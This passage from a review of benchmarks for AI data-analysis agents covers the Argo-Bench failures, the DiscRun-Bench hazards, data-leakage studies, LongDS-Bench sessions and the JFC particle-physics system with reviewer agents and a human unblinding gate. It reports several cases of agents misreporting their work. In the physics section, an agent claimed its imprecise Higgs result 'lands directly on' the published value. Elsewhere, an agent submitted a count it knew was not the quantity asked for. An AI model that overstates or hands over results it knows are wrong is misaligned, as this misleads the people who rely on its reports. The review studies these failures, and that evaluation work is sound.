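| GPT-6 Astra | 27.6% | 51.8 | 39.5 | 48.0 | 71.0 | $2.71 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.8% | 49.5 | 38.4 | 47.6 | 63.4 | $0.49 |
| Kimi K3 | 14.3% | 28.4 | 15.8 | 33.6 | 18.8 | $4.52 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.4% | 5.5 | 0.4 | 9.3 | 0.0 | $0.20 |

These models were available in September 2026, and newer ones would probably score higher. Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 7.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.7), but the next three models score too closely for the test to rank them. Scores also depend on how much reasoning a model is set to do. The table shows each model at its highest reasoning setting. At its lowest, Opus 5.5 averaged only 32.6.

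The share of tasks solved counts a near miss the same as a complete failure. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that such pass/fail marking can hide differences between agents. In one benchmark, the ten best agents had different contest scores but tied when marked only on whether they beat a typical human. The mean score keeps those differences, but it is harder to interpret because 50 points on a fraud task don't mean the same as 50 on a forecast.

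Every task has a worked solution that uses only the warehouse, so the necessary evidence was available. Tomitsuka and colleagues found that in many failing runs, the agent used sound methods but read the wrong record, pursued the wrong objective or measured the wrong quantity. In the counts that follow, each task has up to 47 runs, one for each combination of model and reasoning setting.

### The wrong record

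One task concerns 11 marketing campaigns. Each campaign sent some customers a coupon and others the same message without one. The agent has to report whether each offer paid off for members of the company's subscription scheme and, separately, for everyone else, so it must work out who was a member when each message went out.

The warehouse records membership both as a contract with start and end dates and as a billing history of payments, declined charges and cancellations. When a charge fails, the member loses the benefits after a seven-day grace period. But the company doesn't cancel the contract until about three weeks after the failed charge, so for about two weeks the contract looks active although the customer is no longer a member.

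Twenty-four runs relied on the contract dates. In the milder form of this mistake, the agent counted 7,664 too many messages as sent to members, which is less than 1% of the true total of 861,125. But some groups in the table contained only a few hundred messages, and for one of the 31 offers, the error reversed the result for members, showing a loss as a gain or a gain as a loss. Seven of the 24 runs got every other figure right to within a few dollars, so a manager looking at the dashboard would have had no reason to doubt it.

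Only three runs, by Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol at their highest settings, published the right table. In each, the agent worked out who was a member from the billing history and checked its definition against the orders on which customers had received a member benefit. Opus 5.5 sorted orders by the number of days since the last failed charge. Every order in the first seven days had a benefit and none had one from the eighth day on, which revealed the grace period. GPT-6.1 Sol began with the contract dates, as the failing runs did. It started again after finding 1,057 orders on a single day that had no benefit even though its rule counted the customers as members.

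Some failing runs included a similar check but learned too little from it. At its second-highest setting, Opus 5.5 confirmed that 99.9% of orders with a benefit fell within its membership dates. This check covered only orders with a benefit, so it couldn't reveal customers wrongly counted as members. Sonnet 5.5 at the same setting found the discrepancy and tried two new rules, but it chose the one that 1,247 orders contradicted over the one that 976 contradicted.

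Agents make this kind of mistake on real data too. Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, tested an internal agent at Thumbtack, an online marketplace. When they asked it to compare first-quarter revenue with the previous year's, its figures came within about 0.3% of the reference, so the answer would have passed a check of the headline number alone. But the agent had used a different table from the one the company's experts prescribed, and it had skipped the breakdown needed to explain why revenue changed.

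### The wrong objective

In another Argo-Bench task, the agent has to decide where to cut $9.6 million from the $24 million the company pays couriers in bonuses. The company offers these bonuses to avoid paying surge rates, which are higher rates for times when couriers are scarce. The basic prompt doesn't include this reason.

GPT-6 Astra analysed the data carefully. It found zones and hours in which the company had withheld bonuses at random, a natural experiment for measuring their effect. It estimated how many extra hours of courier time each bonus bought and cut the bonuses that bought the fewest. In the simulation, the extra surge pay cost more than the cuts saved, and the plan lost $86,281. Astra scored zero because cutting every bonus by the same proportion would have saved $402,037.

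Opus 5.5 worked out from the same prompt that bonuses replace surge pay, and it cut the bonuses that saved the least surge pay per dollar. Its plan saved $3.09 million of a possible $3.12 million and scored 99. Both plans met the budget, so a check that only confirmed the size of the cut would have passed both. The difference in value depends on how the simulator models couriers' behaviour, and no real company has confirmed that model.

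A prompt that explained the purpose of the bonuses and mentioned the random experiment raised the mean score across the 47 runs from 18.5 to 61.7. Astra's score rose from 0 to 74.9. Most of the models evidently had the statistical skill to produce a much better plan but lacked context that any manager at the company could have given them in a sentence. However, the improvement came from both hints together, and the mention of the experiment showed the agent where to find its evidence. Lack of skill also explains some of the low scores, since Opus 5.5 inferred the purpose without help and the average with both hints was still well below 100.

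More context doesn't always help. In a task about couriers who steal orders, a longer prompt described the scheme and recommended learning from how the company's fraud software had treated suspects earlier in the year. GPT-6 Astra trained statistical models on those decisions. Measured against the software's labels, the models separated thieves from honest couriers well, with a concordance of 0.93. But 254 of the 456 suspects the software had left active were thieves, so the models had learned to miss the same kind of thief. Astra caught none of the 78 thieves in the new group.

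With a shorter prompt that left out the recommendation, Astra compared delivery records with the customers' buildings instead. It caught 40 thieves and banned no innocent couriers. Across all 47 runs, the shorter prompt raised the mean score from 8.8 to 32.0. A person who supplies context can therefore pass on a mistaken belief about which records to trust.

### The wrong quantity

The courier app reports its location at every step of a delivery and every half hour while the courier waits for work. In one task, the agent has to count the reports the app sent each month. The warehouse stores every delivery report but only one report an hour from each waiting courier, so its row count is lower than the number of reports sent.

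Forty-six of the 47 runs got all twelve months wrong. In 29 of them, the agent gave the same figure for January, 13,575,751, when the true number was 14,541,453. No model had more than four runs, so at least eight models gave that figure. In the eye study, identical mistakes came from repeated runs of a single model, but here a gap in the data led models from several companies to make the same mistake. Asking a second company's model would therefore have offered little protection.

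GPT-6 Astra wrote that its count did not establish how many reports the app had sent, but submitted the count anyway. That note would have warned anyone who read it, but a system that passed on only the number would have lost the warning. Sonnet 5.5, at its highest setting, produced the only successful run. It estimated the number of missing half-hourly reports from gaps in the reports' identification numbers and checked the result against a second count.

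Some of these failures came from the wording of the question. All 47 runs failed a task that asked how many orders the company had turned away because kitchens were full. The researchers accept that their original prompt was unclear, and 18 runs passed after they specified that they meant refusals by the platform, not by the restaurants.

Automatic checks on the form of an answer caught few of the errors. The system checks details such as the columns and data types before accepting a dashboard table. Of the 1,750 tables that passed, 66.9% contained wrong values. Matching totals can also hide an error. In a task about payments withheld from restaurants, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra agreed on every year-end total. But Astra used the payment date, as the answer key required, while Opus used the date each payment cleared the bank. Opus's choice changed one of the main results by 7.3%, and it scored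 zero.

### Overconfident forecasts

In 72 tasks, the agent must predict a figure for a later month and give an 80% interval, a range that should contain the true value 80% of the time. Interval coverage is the share of these ranges that contain the true value. If coverage is well below 80%, the forecaster is overconfident.

The scoring rewards intervals that reflect the agent's actual uncertainty. It adds the width of the interval to ten times the distance by which the true value falls outside it, and a lower total is better. Lowering the upper limit by a dollar always reduces the width by one dollar, but it adds ten to the penalty whenever the true value lies above the limit. The two effects balance when the true value lies above the limit one time in ten. The same reasoning applies to the lower limit, so an agent does best with an 80% interval that leaves a 10% chance on each side. The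 grade also depends on the error in the agent's single best guess.

Despite this incentive, only 2,040 of 4,553 intervals contained the true value, a coverage of 44.8%. This figure includes weak models and low reasoning settings, so it doesn't measure the best agents. The forecasts also aren't independent, since they all concern one simulated year. December was unusually hard to predict because the agents had no data from an earlier holiday rush. But for tasks outside December where the researchers could compare the agents with a simple formula, the agents' coverage was no better, at 44.7%. The formula predicts no change from the last known month and sets its interval by how much the figure has moved before. Its intervals contained the true value in 21 of 32 cases, or 66%.

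One task was to forecast the top-up payments that the company owes when couriers earn less than the legal minimum. A higher minimum took effect on April 1, 2024. On the same day the company began to restrict when couriers could log in, and it kept tightening the limits. Top-ups fell from $1.44 million in April to $33,266 in May. The prompt described the restrictions and gave the number of hours the company expected couriers to be online in May, so an agent could work out that top-ups would fall. Opus 5.5 scored 72 and GPT-6 Astra scored −17, on a scale where 100 is a perfect forecast and zero is about as accurate as a typical simple forecast.

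The forecasting scores in the table can make the models look worse than they are, because each score depends on the simple forecast that sets its scale. One set of forecasts of couriers' basic pay had a typical error of 1.57% and averaged 84.7 points, but would have averaged 6.0 on the scale of a stricter version of the task. Coverage doesn't have this problem, but it requires a record of past forecasts and outcomes, because a reader can't tell from a single interval that it is too narrow.

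### One attempt in a tidy warehouse

Each model attempted each task only once per reasoning setting, so individual successes may not repeat, and averages over 210 tasks are more dependable than any single example. In a task about restaurants that colluded on false refunds, GPT-6 Astra froze payments to all the guilty restaurants it had to find, and to no innocent ones, at its lowest and second-highest settings, but failed to do so at the other two. At Thumbtack, Kolli and colleagues ran 50 questions three times each on the more capable of two versions of their agent. On 41 of the questions, the agent changed the tables it used or its interpretation of the question between runs.

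The simulated data also contained clues to some of the answers. The refunds the researchers inserted for the collusion task charged restaurants unusual percentages, found at only 98 restaurants. An agent that noticed this could narrow its search to those 98, a shortcut that real fraud wouldn't offer.

The warehouse was unusually tidy, with no outdated tables that contradicted current ones. Three consultants with long experience of such systems called this the biggest difference from their customers' data. Tomitsuka and colleagues deliberately left out such contradictions because the right answer would otherwise have depended on unwritten conventions. This made the tasks easier than real ones, but they were harder in another way, because the agents could not ask a colleague what the bonuses were for or look up the official definition of a member, as a new analyst at a real company could. The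 researchers therefore use the scores to compare agents, not to predict how often one would succeed at a real company.

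## Faults in data preparation and in long sessions

Tomitsuka and colleagues kept contradictory tables out of their warehouse, and the eye researchers gave their agent data that people had already cleaned. Most analyses start from rougher data, such as files in different units, documentation that no longer matches the data, or lists with missing cases. An agent that prepares such data has to notice and handle these problems, then apply its decisions consistently in every later step.

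### Noticing a hazard and dealing with it

*Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, by Chen and Arifuzzaman, gives an example from finance in which an agent has to calculate monthly returns for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The membership file lists each date's companies in a single cell, separated by commas, but the agent expects one column per company. The agent may keep rewriting its code until it runs out of attempts, in which case the run fails visibly. It could also take only the first company in each cell and produce a normal-looking table that tracks one stock instead of the whole index.

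The DiscRun-Bench benchmark has ten families of tasks, with data ranging from river flows to restaurant inspections. Each family contains several versions of the same job. One version doesn't mention any hazard, and most of the others name a hazard in the prompt. An agent that fails only without the warning can handle the hazard but didn't notice it. If it also fails with the warning, failing to notice the hazard was not the only difficulty.

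To pass, an agent has to produce the right values and report the hazard. Software compares the values with the correct ones and searches the written answer for key phrases about the hazard. Checking the values matters because an agent can mention a problem without dealing with it. In one task, GPT-4o-mini repeated terms from the documentation in its explanation, but its code did not follow the documented policy.

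Chen and Arifuzzaman tested four models. When the prompt named a hazard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 70% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 57%, GPT-4o-mini 9% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite none. Newer models have since replaced all of them except possibly Haiku 4.5, which is far behind the leading models.

The pass rates don't show clearly how much a warning helps. Sonnet also passed seven of the ten tasks without a warning, and the two kinds of task have different pass criteria. A larger set of runs, in which Haiku attempted each task three times, gives a better measure. Haiku reported 57% of the hazards that the prompt did not name and 76% of those that the prompt named. So Haiku often failed to notice a hazard, but it also failed to report about a quarter of the hazards it had been warned about.

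Sonnet and Haiku together missed only one of 38 hazards involving units of measurement, but they missed 36 of 37 in which the documentation gave the wrong format for the file. Not every such omission means bad data, because an agent can read the file correctly without mentioning the error, but the next person to use the documentation gets no warning.

Extra documentation did not always help. In a task that required merging World Bank figures with a second source, Sonnet passed when it had only the data files, but when it also had the notes and format descriptions, it reached its step limit before submitting a valid answer.

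### Asking about hazards in advance

Chen and Arifuzzaman then added a scaffold, an extra layer of the harness, to Haiku. Before the analysis, the model writes a short plan covering the goals, likely input files and topics the answer should address. Afterwards, the model reviews the answer while a program checks the files' format. The harness then accepts the answer, sends the agent back with corrections or refers the case to a person. The scaffold is not given information about the hazards in a particular dataset.

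| | Haiku 4.5 alone | Haiku 4.5 with scaffold | Sonnet 4.6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed hazards reported | 57% | 74% | – |
| Named hazards reported | 76% | 93% | – |
| Main reporting rate | 74% | 90% | 85% |
| Mean task score (maximum 1) | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Runs passed | 46% | 62% | 67% |

With the scaffold, Haiku outscored Sonnet at about a quarter of the list price, although Sonnet still passed slightly more runs.

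In 22 of 147 runs without the scaffold, Haiku wrapped an otherwise acceptable answer in an extra layer of formatting, and the grading software rejected it. The scaffold accepts such answers, which accounts for 48% of the improvement in Haiku's score but has nothing to do with understanding the data. Planning accounts for 57% and the final review for only 6%, while tasks on which the scaffold made results worse subtract 10%.

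The final review probably achieved little because it covered only the submitted answer and the file format, with no new checks on the data. A reviewer who sees just a tidy table of returns can't tell that it covers only one company.

Chen and Arifuzzaman conclude that silent failure depends substantially on what the agent's loop requires. The eye study is consistent with this, since its agent ran diagnostic tests once the researchers requested them. But the evidence from DiscRun-Bench comes mainly from one small model, and the scaffold did not help GPT-4o-mini or Flash-Lite. The repaired formatting may also explain some of the rise in reported hazards, because the researchers could not use the saved outputs to separate the two effects.

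A warning is also of limited use when the agent misunderstands what a variable means. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) tested agents on reusing published neuroscience data and found that simple execution errors were rare. Some agents found the right data but used the wrong procedure to process them, while others misunderstood what the data represented. Agents often made different mistakes on different attempts, unlike the agent in the eye study. The researchers recommend publishing working analysis code with a dataset, so that an agent can see how the dataset's creators meant it to be interpreted.

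### Data leakage

Some preparation mistakes make a result look better than it is. One finance task in DiscRun-Bench contains a trap of this kind, survivorship bias. An analyst who calculates an index's past returns from today's list of members leaves out companies that have since failed, so investing in the index looks more profitable than it was.

This is a form of data leakage, which means building a model with information that would not be available when the model is applied. Suppose the school from the first section wants to predict each spring which pupils will fail the summer test, so that teachers can help them in time. It has records for 100 of last year's pupils, of whom 20 failed. One column shows who attended a resit class, but the school filled it in after the test. Eighteen of the pupils who failed attended the class, as did two who passed and wanted a better mark.

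An agent could predict failure from that column or from the previous autumn's marks. Predicting from the table relies on this year's pupils resembling last year's.

| Predictor and data | Failing pupils identified | Passing pupils wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resit class, last year's records | 18 of 20 | 2 of 80 | 96% |
| Autumn marks, last year's records | 10 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 82% |
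| Resit class, this spring | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 80% |
| Autumn marks, this spring | 10 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 82% |

The model with 96% accuracy relies on resit-class attendance, so it flags no one in spring, when no pupil has attended a resit class yet. Its accuracy falls only to 80%, because most pupils pass, but it cannot identify those who need help. An agent that selects the model with the highest accuracy on last year's records will choose this one.

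Leakage can also occur when an analyst tests a model. Analysts usually build a model on one part of the data, the training set, and measure its accuracy on the rest, the test set. The school's table contained pupil P11 twice. If one copy goes into the training set and the other into the test set, the model can predict correctly for P11 because it has memorised the training copy. If a fifth of the test rows also appear in the training set, a model that predicts correctly for 70% of new pupils and all of the copied ones will appear to be 76% accurate.

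*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) compared five kinds of leakage by running each analysis with and without the mistake on the same split of the data. The largest and most consistent exaggerations came from mistakes that used the outcomes or the test rows directly. Duplicates harmed random forests most, a method that combines many decision trees. Logistic regression, a simpler method for yes-or-no outcomes, was affected more when the analyst used the test data to choose which variables to include.

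Human researchers often make these mistakes. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) cites Kapoor and Narayanan's catalogue of 294 papers with documented leakage, across 17 fields. The standard precaution is to separate the test data before any preparation that learns from the data, but published code rarely does this.

Agents that build clinical models make the same mistake, according to *LeakBench* (2026). The researchers first tried a conventional automatic procedure that adds variables when they improve a model's score. It selected every leaking variable in all ten repetitions, and changing the score made no difference. They then tested four locally run language models, with and without pressure to achieve high accuracy, and all of them leaked. The models passed 67% to 83% of the individual checks but failed the decisive one, so a reviewer who counted passed checks would have judged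 them too favourably.

Leakage exaggerates some scores more than others. On one set of real records, it raised AUPRC, a score for how well a model picks out rare cases, by 0.38. It raised AUROC, the equivalent of concordance for yes-or-no outcomes, by only 0.07. A doctor who saw only AUROC might not notice anything unusual. In a comparison using records from several hospitals, AUPRC was 0.28 with leakage and 0.14 without it.

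*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends shuffling the outcomes at random and rerunning the whole analysis, a quick test that can expose some leakage. The shuffled outcomes bear no relation to the pupils, so a sound procedure should do no better than chance. But if an agent picks the ten most promising of 1,000 columns using all the pupils, including those in the test set, some columns will match the shuffled outcomes by luck in both the training and test sets, and accuracy will stay above chance.

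But shuffling would not expose the fault in the resit column. Shuffling breaks the link between attending the class and failing, so accuracy would fall to chance as it should, and the analysis would pass. Finding the fault requires knowing when the school filled in the column, which cannot be worked out from the numbers.

### Errors along a chain of steps

A leaking column or misread file is more likely to go unnoticed when a task has many parts. Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) assembled 344 tasks for *AgenticDataBench* and had experts label the operations each solution requires, such as handling missing values or merging tables. They took 102 tasks from work at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, and generated the other 242 for public datasets. On average, a task requires 23.5 labelled operations and 114 lines of code.

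If an agent got each operation right 98% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would complete about 62% of such tasks (0.98^23.5) without a mistake. At 95% per operation, it would complete 30%. These are rough estimates, because agents can correct some of their mistakes and others don't affect the result.

Labelling the operations helps researchers locate a fault, which is otherwise hard even when a program stops with an error. Zhou and colleagues point out that the error message often describes a later symptom and gives little indication of which earlier step caused it.

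Lei, Meng and colleagues (2025) measured in *DAComp* how far errors spread through a chain of data-preparation steps. In 30 of their tasks, the agent writes code that turns raw business tables into a series of cleaner and more specialised ones. They first scored each step by running its code on correct input. They then scored the whole chain, giving a step no credit if anything it depended on was wrong.

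Suppose an agent builds three tables for the school, one with cleaned pupil records, one that joins them to the scores and one with the group averages. If only the cleaning code is wrong and each step counts equally, the agent scores 67 out of 100 when the steps are judged separately and zero when they are judged as a chain. GPT-5, the best model in the test, scored 62.0 on separate steps and 30.8 on the chain, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.3 and 27.7. Newer models have replaced every model in that study. The chain score is severe, because a small error in an early table makes everything built on it count as wrong.

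### One stage or the whole pipeline

An agent can also do worse on one stage of an analysis just because it has to handle the others too. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, using experiments in which scientists switch particular nerve cells in flies on or off with light. The analysis starts with video of the flies and ends with a statistical test of whether switching the cells changed how long each foot stays on the ground.

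The researchers divided the work into seven stages:

- Follow each fly's body through the video.
- Convert the tracks to a common coordinate system.
- Calculate features of the flies' behaviour from the tracks.
- Identify when each fly is walking.
- Locate 21 points on its body.
- Divide each leg's movement into steps.
- Compare ten genetic lines of flies with a control group.

Agents were given each stage separately, with three attempts, and were also asked to carry out the entire analysis. One prompt for the full task included all the instructions for the individual stages, while the other described only the raw data and the scientific goal.

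When correct labels existed, an agent passed if its score was at least (1 − ε) times the scientists' score, where ε was a small tolerance chosen for each stage. For example, if the scientists' method was 90% accurate and ε was 0.05, the agent needed at least 85.5% accuracy. When no labels existed, the agent's output had to be within a set distance of the scientists' output. While preparing the tests, the researchers found bugs in the scientists' code that peer review had not caught, so here too the reference results needed checking.

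When given a single stage, the agents, including ones running on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, nearly always succeeded at calculating behavioural features and identifying walking. Most also managed the coordinate conversion and the body points. In the full analysis, even with all the stage instructions, they passed the coordinate, body-point and walking stages less often. The researchers tested those three stages independently of earlier outputs, so errors from earlier stages can't explain the decline. The researchers suggest that agents struggle to manage long instructions and sustain attention over an extended task.

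No agent got the final statistical comparison right in the full analysis, although agents running on Opus 4.6 had passed it as a separate stage. That failure is weaker evidence of a problem with long tasks, because the full analysis included at least one stage, tracking the flies' bodies, that no agent could do even in isolation. Both models now have successors that may do better.

The agents struggled most when they had no set measure of success and had to judge their own work. For body tracking, they had neither correct labels nor a score to improve. They sometimes drew their intermediate results and inspected the images, as a scientist would, but mostly misread them or did not respond appropriately. In other stages, they could monitor their progress using a stated score and threshold. Body tracking may also be inherently harder, since it involves telling several flies apart when one hides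 another.

### Losing track of the current definition

In the fly experiment, the agent received its instructions at the start. In an ordinary working session, a person makes one request after another, changing the filters and definitions along the way. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 68 such sessions, built from public analysis notebooks. They have 2,225 requests, or turns, in total, about 33 per session. On average, a request depends on earlier ones that are 11.3 turns back.

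The agent keeps its code and tables throughout a session, but it has to track which version of each still applies. An update changes a definition for all later requests, a counterfactual changes it for one request, and a rollback restores an earlier version.

In a 36-turn session on market opportunities for Netflix, the user asks at turn 18 what would happen if the duration cutoff for long films were different. The agent has to use the new cutoff for that answer and then restore the old one. If it leaves the new cutoff in place, every later calculation that depends on the cutoff will be wrong, and no error will appear.

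At turn 24, the user asks about the effect of a penalty that lowers a market's score when its titles are concentrated among a few directors. The agent has to take the top markets from turn 23 but look up the scores they had at turn 12, before the penalty. With invented numbers and a list of two top markets, the task looks like this:

| Market | Score at turn 12 | Current score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 72 |
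| B | 75 | 74 |
| C | 78 | 60 |

The current top two are B and A, and the penalty lowered their scores by 1 and 8 points. An agent that has overwritten the old scores will compare the current scores with themselves and report no effect. An agent that rolls back too much will also restore the old top two, A and C, and report losses of 8 and 18 points. All three answers look equally plausible to someone who hasn't followed the session.

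The best of the five models answered fewer than half of the requests correctly. Accuracy is the share of correct answers in each session, averaged across sessions.

| Model | Average accuracy | Average steps per session |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.45% | 118 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.50% | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.56% | 170 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.72% | 115 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.97% | 133 |

Newer models have replaced at least the first four. The averages also combine very different results across subjects. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 78% of the requests about education but only 11% of those about sports.

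Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenths of a session. Later requests are harder in themselves because they combine more earlier results, and a single early mistake can spoil many answers, so the size of the drop does not show how much the agents forgot. An agent that builds a faulty table at turn 3 of 33 and keeps using it could give 31 wrong answers. Xu and colleagues attribute 52% to 69% of the failures, depending on the model, to such long-range errors, mostly mistakes that spread or confusion about which version applied. Rollbacks were the hardest type of request, followed by counterfactuals and updates.

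Taking more steps did not reliably help. Sonnet 4.6 took about two and a half times as many steps as GPT-5.4 but scored slightly lower. The agents could take up to 40 steps per request, but even Sonnet averaged about five, so most wrong answers probably did not come from running out of steps. An agent with the wrong scores at turn 24 could rerun its calculation ten times and get the same answer, because nothing in the output would prompt it to look back at turn 12. But Xu and colleagues did not compare the same model at several step limits, so a model might still do better if it used extra steps to recheck old definitions.

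On a sample of the sessions, OpenAI's Codex, a more capable coding agent, scored only 4.38 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro with the standard harness. Codex may have had an advantage because the researchers had used it to write most of the sessions and help check them.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, marked the answers and agreed with human markers 93% of the time, so marking errors can't account for most of the failures. The sessions were harder than some real ones, because the researchers removed reminders of earlier filters and definitions from the requests. They also fixed the requests in advance, so nobody could correct a wrong answer before moving on. A user who restates the current definitions each time might get better results, but would then have to keep track of the analysis themselves.

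## Particle physics measurements from a short prompt

Late in the LongDS-Bench sessions, agents often lost track of which definition applied. Just Furnish Context (JFC), a system built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), divides a long analysis into phases, each ending with a written document that the next phase starts from. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) used JFC to carry out whole particle physics measurements that required a person to act only once.

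A collider smashes beams of particles together, and a detector records what comes out of each collision, or event. Physicists want to study certain events, called the signal, but a much larger number, called the background, look similar. To estimate how many events belong to each group, physicists compare the data with simulations of the collisions and the detector. Such an analysis often takes a graduate student years.

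The June 2026 version of the paper presents six analyses, all done by Claude Opus 4.8. Five use archived data from ALEPH, a detector at the Large Electron-Positron collider, which CERN closed in 2000. The sixth uses public 2012 data from CMS, a detector at the Large Hadron Collider. Each analysis took about ten hours, including waits for usage limits to reset, on a subscription costing about $200 a month. That price does not include the time physicists spent checking the results.

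### Phases and documents

An orchestrator agent assigns each task to another agent and writes no analysis code itself. The assigned agent starts with no memory of earlier tasks and receives only the documents and instructions it needs. The agents record decisions and failed attempts in a log that they can add to but not rewrite.

| Phase | What the agent does | Written product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strategy | Surveys published analyses, plans the event selection and background estimates, lists sources of uncertainty | Analysis plan |
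| 2. Exploration | Takes stock of the data, checks their quality and ranks the variables | Exploration report |
| 3. Processing | Writes the selection and background code, and tests whether the method recovers known values | Selection report |
| 4a. Expected results | Builds the statistical model and runs it on simulated data | Report on expected results, first full draft of the analysis note |
| 4b. Partial unblinding | Runs the analysis on a random 10% of the real data | Report on partial results, updated note |
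| 4c. Full unblinding | Runs it on all the real data, after a person approves | Report on full results, updated note |
| 5. Documentation | Prepares the final figures and text | Final note, typically 50 to 100 pages |

### Reviewers with different instructions

Each phase has to pass a review before the next begins. For the most important phases, several agents review the work separately.

The physics reviewer sees only the original prompt and the document under review. JFC withholds its methodology, conventions, checklists and earlier review comments from this agent so that it judges the work as an outside referee would. A reviewer working from JFC's rules could easily miss an important source of uncertainty if the rules left it out. The critical reviewer does have the rules and checks the work against them line by line. Other agents suggest improvements and check the citations and layout.

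The plot validator runs fixed checks in code instead of looking at the images. For example, it tests that no event count is negative, that each further selection step never increases the number of events, and that the same process has the same count in different plots. Some findings, such as a fit that fails to converge or a prediction with no uncertainty, automatically block the phase. These checks mainly catch impossible or extreme values, so they would not have caught the school's average of 31.7 marks, which was wrong but possible.

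An arbiter agent then reads all the reviews and the document. It sends the work back if it finds a blocking problem that the agent can fix within the phase. If the problem is more fundamental, the arbiter calls for a person's judgment or a change to an earlier phase. It cannot downgrade the plot validator's automatic blocks, and it passes the work only when no blocking or important problems remain.

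All of these agents run on Opus 4.8. Different instructions may lead them to find different problems, but they could still share mistakes that come from the model's training, as repeated runs did in the eye study.

### Blinding and the human gate

Blinding means hiding the part of the data that contains the answer until the method is fixed. In the school example, the strength of the evidence depended on whether P04 counted as tutored. Having to decide before seeing any scores prevents an analyst from comparing both results, choosing the more welcome one and giving a respectable reason for it. According to *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), holding back the data also stops an automatic procedure from adapting to chance fluctuations. Unblinding is irreversible, so a mistake discovered afterwards can invalidate months of work.

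JFC unblinds in three steps, running the analysis first on simulated data, then on 10% of the real data, and then on all of it. The 10% sample is meant to expose serious faults without revealing the full result. With a tenth of the data, the uncertainty due to chance is about three times as large (√10 ≈ 3.2).

For most of these measurements, however, chance contributes little to the total uncertainty, which comes mostly from the method and the detector, so the 10% sample reveals most of the answer. For the mass of the Z boson, a heavy particle that carries the weak force, the error bar would have been about 0.041 with a tenth of the data and was 0.040 with all of it.

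After the reviewers pass the 10% results, the run stops and a person receives a summary, the partial results, the review verdict and a seven-item checklist, with links to the full documents. The person can approve the final step, request changes or halt the run. Moreno and colleagues argue that agents can carry out and review an analysis but that a person should decide when to unblind it.

How well the human review gate works depends on how carefully the person checks the analysis. Reading the agents' summary takes minutes, but a thorough check requires reading a long note and its code. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* warns that verifying a complex agent-written analysis can become as hard as writing it by hand.

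### Eight agreements out of nine

The table compares the agent's results with published ones. The figure after each ± sign is one standard deviation, and masses and widths are in GeV. All the rows except the last concern the Z boson and its decays.

| Quantity | Published | Agent | Agent's error bar compared with published | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z mass (GeV) | 91.1885 ± 0.0031 | 91.164 ± 0.040 | 13 times | −0.6 |
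| Z width (GeV) | 2.4951 ± 0.0043 | 2.4508 ± 0.0124 | 3 times | −3.4 |
| Peak rate of Z decays to hadrons (nanobarns) | 41.559 ± 0.058 | 42.47 ± 0.69 | 12 times | +1.3 |
| Types of light neutrino | 2.984 ± 0.008 | 2.86 ± 0.17 | 21 times | −0.7 |
| Share of hadronic decays to bottom quarks | 0.2158 ± 0.0014 | 0.214 ± 0.023 | 16 times | −0.1 |
| Forward-backward asymmetry of bottom quarks | 0.0927 ± 0.0052 | 0.070 ± 0.025 | 5 times | −0.9 |
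| Weak mixing angle (sin²θ) | 0.2330 ± 0.0009 | 0.2369 ± 0.0047 | 5 times | +0.8 |
| Strength of the strong force | 0.1180 ± 0.0009 | 0.106 ± 0.020 | 22 times | −0.6 |
| Higgs signal strength | 1.01 ± 0.41 | 1.20 ± 1.13 | 3 times | +0.2 |

The last column gives the difference between the two values divided by √(σ₁² + σ₂²), where σ₁ and σ₂ are their error bars. Eight of the nine results lie within two standard deviations of the published value. The ninth, the Z width, is 3.4 standard deviations below it.

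Because the calculation divides by the error bars, an imprecise result agrees more easily than a precise one. The agent's Z mass is 0.0247 GeV too low, and its error bar is 13 times as wide as the published one. If the two error bars had been equally narrow, the difference would have been 5.6 standard deviations. If the agent's error bar on the Z width had also been 13 times the published one, the difference in width would have shrunk from 3.4 standard deviations to 0.8.

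The formula also treats the two results as independent, although many of the published values come from ALEPH too. Results based on overlapping data should agree more closely than independent results.

Public archives often lack the calibration data that the original teams used, so an agent should report the extra uncertainty. How much the extra uncertainty matters depends on the question. For example, the agent's estimate of 2.86 ± 0.17 types of light neutrino is far less precise than the published one, but it clearly rules out two types or four.

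The Higgs result, by contrast, can't distinguish the predicted signal (a value of 1) from no signal (a value of 0). Moreno and colleagues repeated that analysis once each with GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable's best estimate was negative but within about one standard deviation of the prediction. Moreno and colleagues warn against treating the Higgs result as precise, but the agent wrote in its summary that the result "lands directly on" the published measurement.

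### A measurement with nothing to compare it with

One of the ALEPH analyses measured the Lund jet plane, which, as far as Moreno and colleagues know, nobody had measured in electron-positron collisions. When a Z boson decays into a quark and an antiquark, each sends out further particles in a series of splittings, which the Lund jet plane maps by angle and momentum. From about 1.3 million events, the agent found an average of 4.751 ± 0.224 primary splittings on each side of an event.

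No published value was available, so the agent could only test whether its answer was stable. A different method of correcting for the detector changed the average by 0.19%, and data from other years agreed to within 0.11%. But only one simulated sample included the full detector, so a fault in that simulation could affect all these results in the same way.

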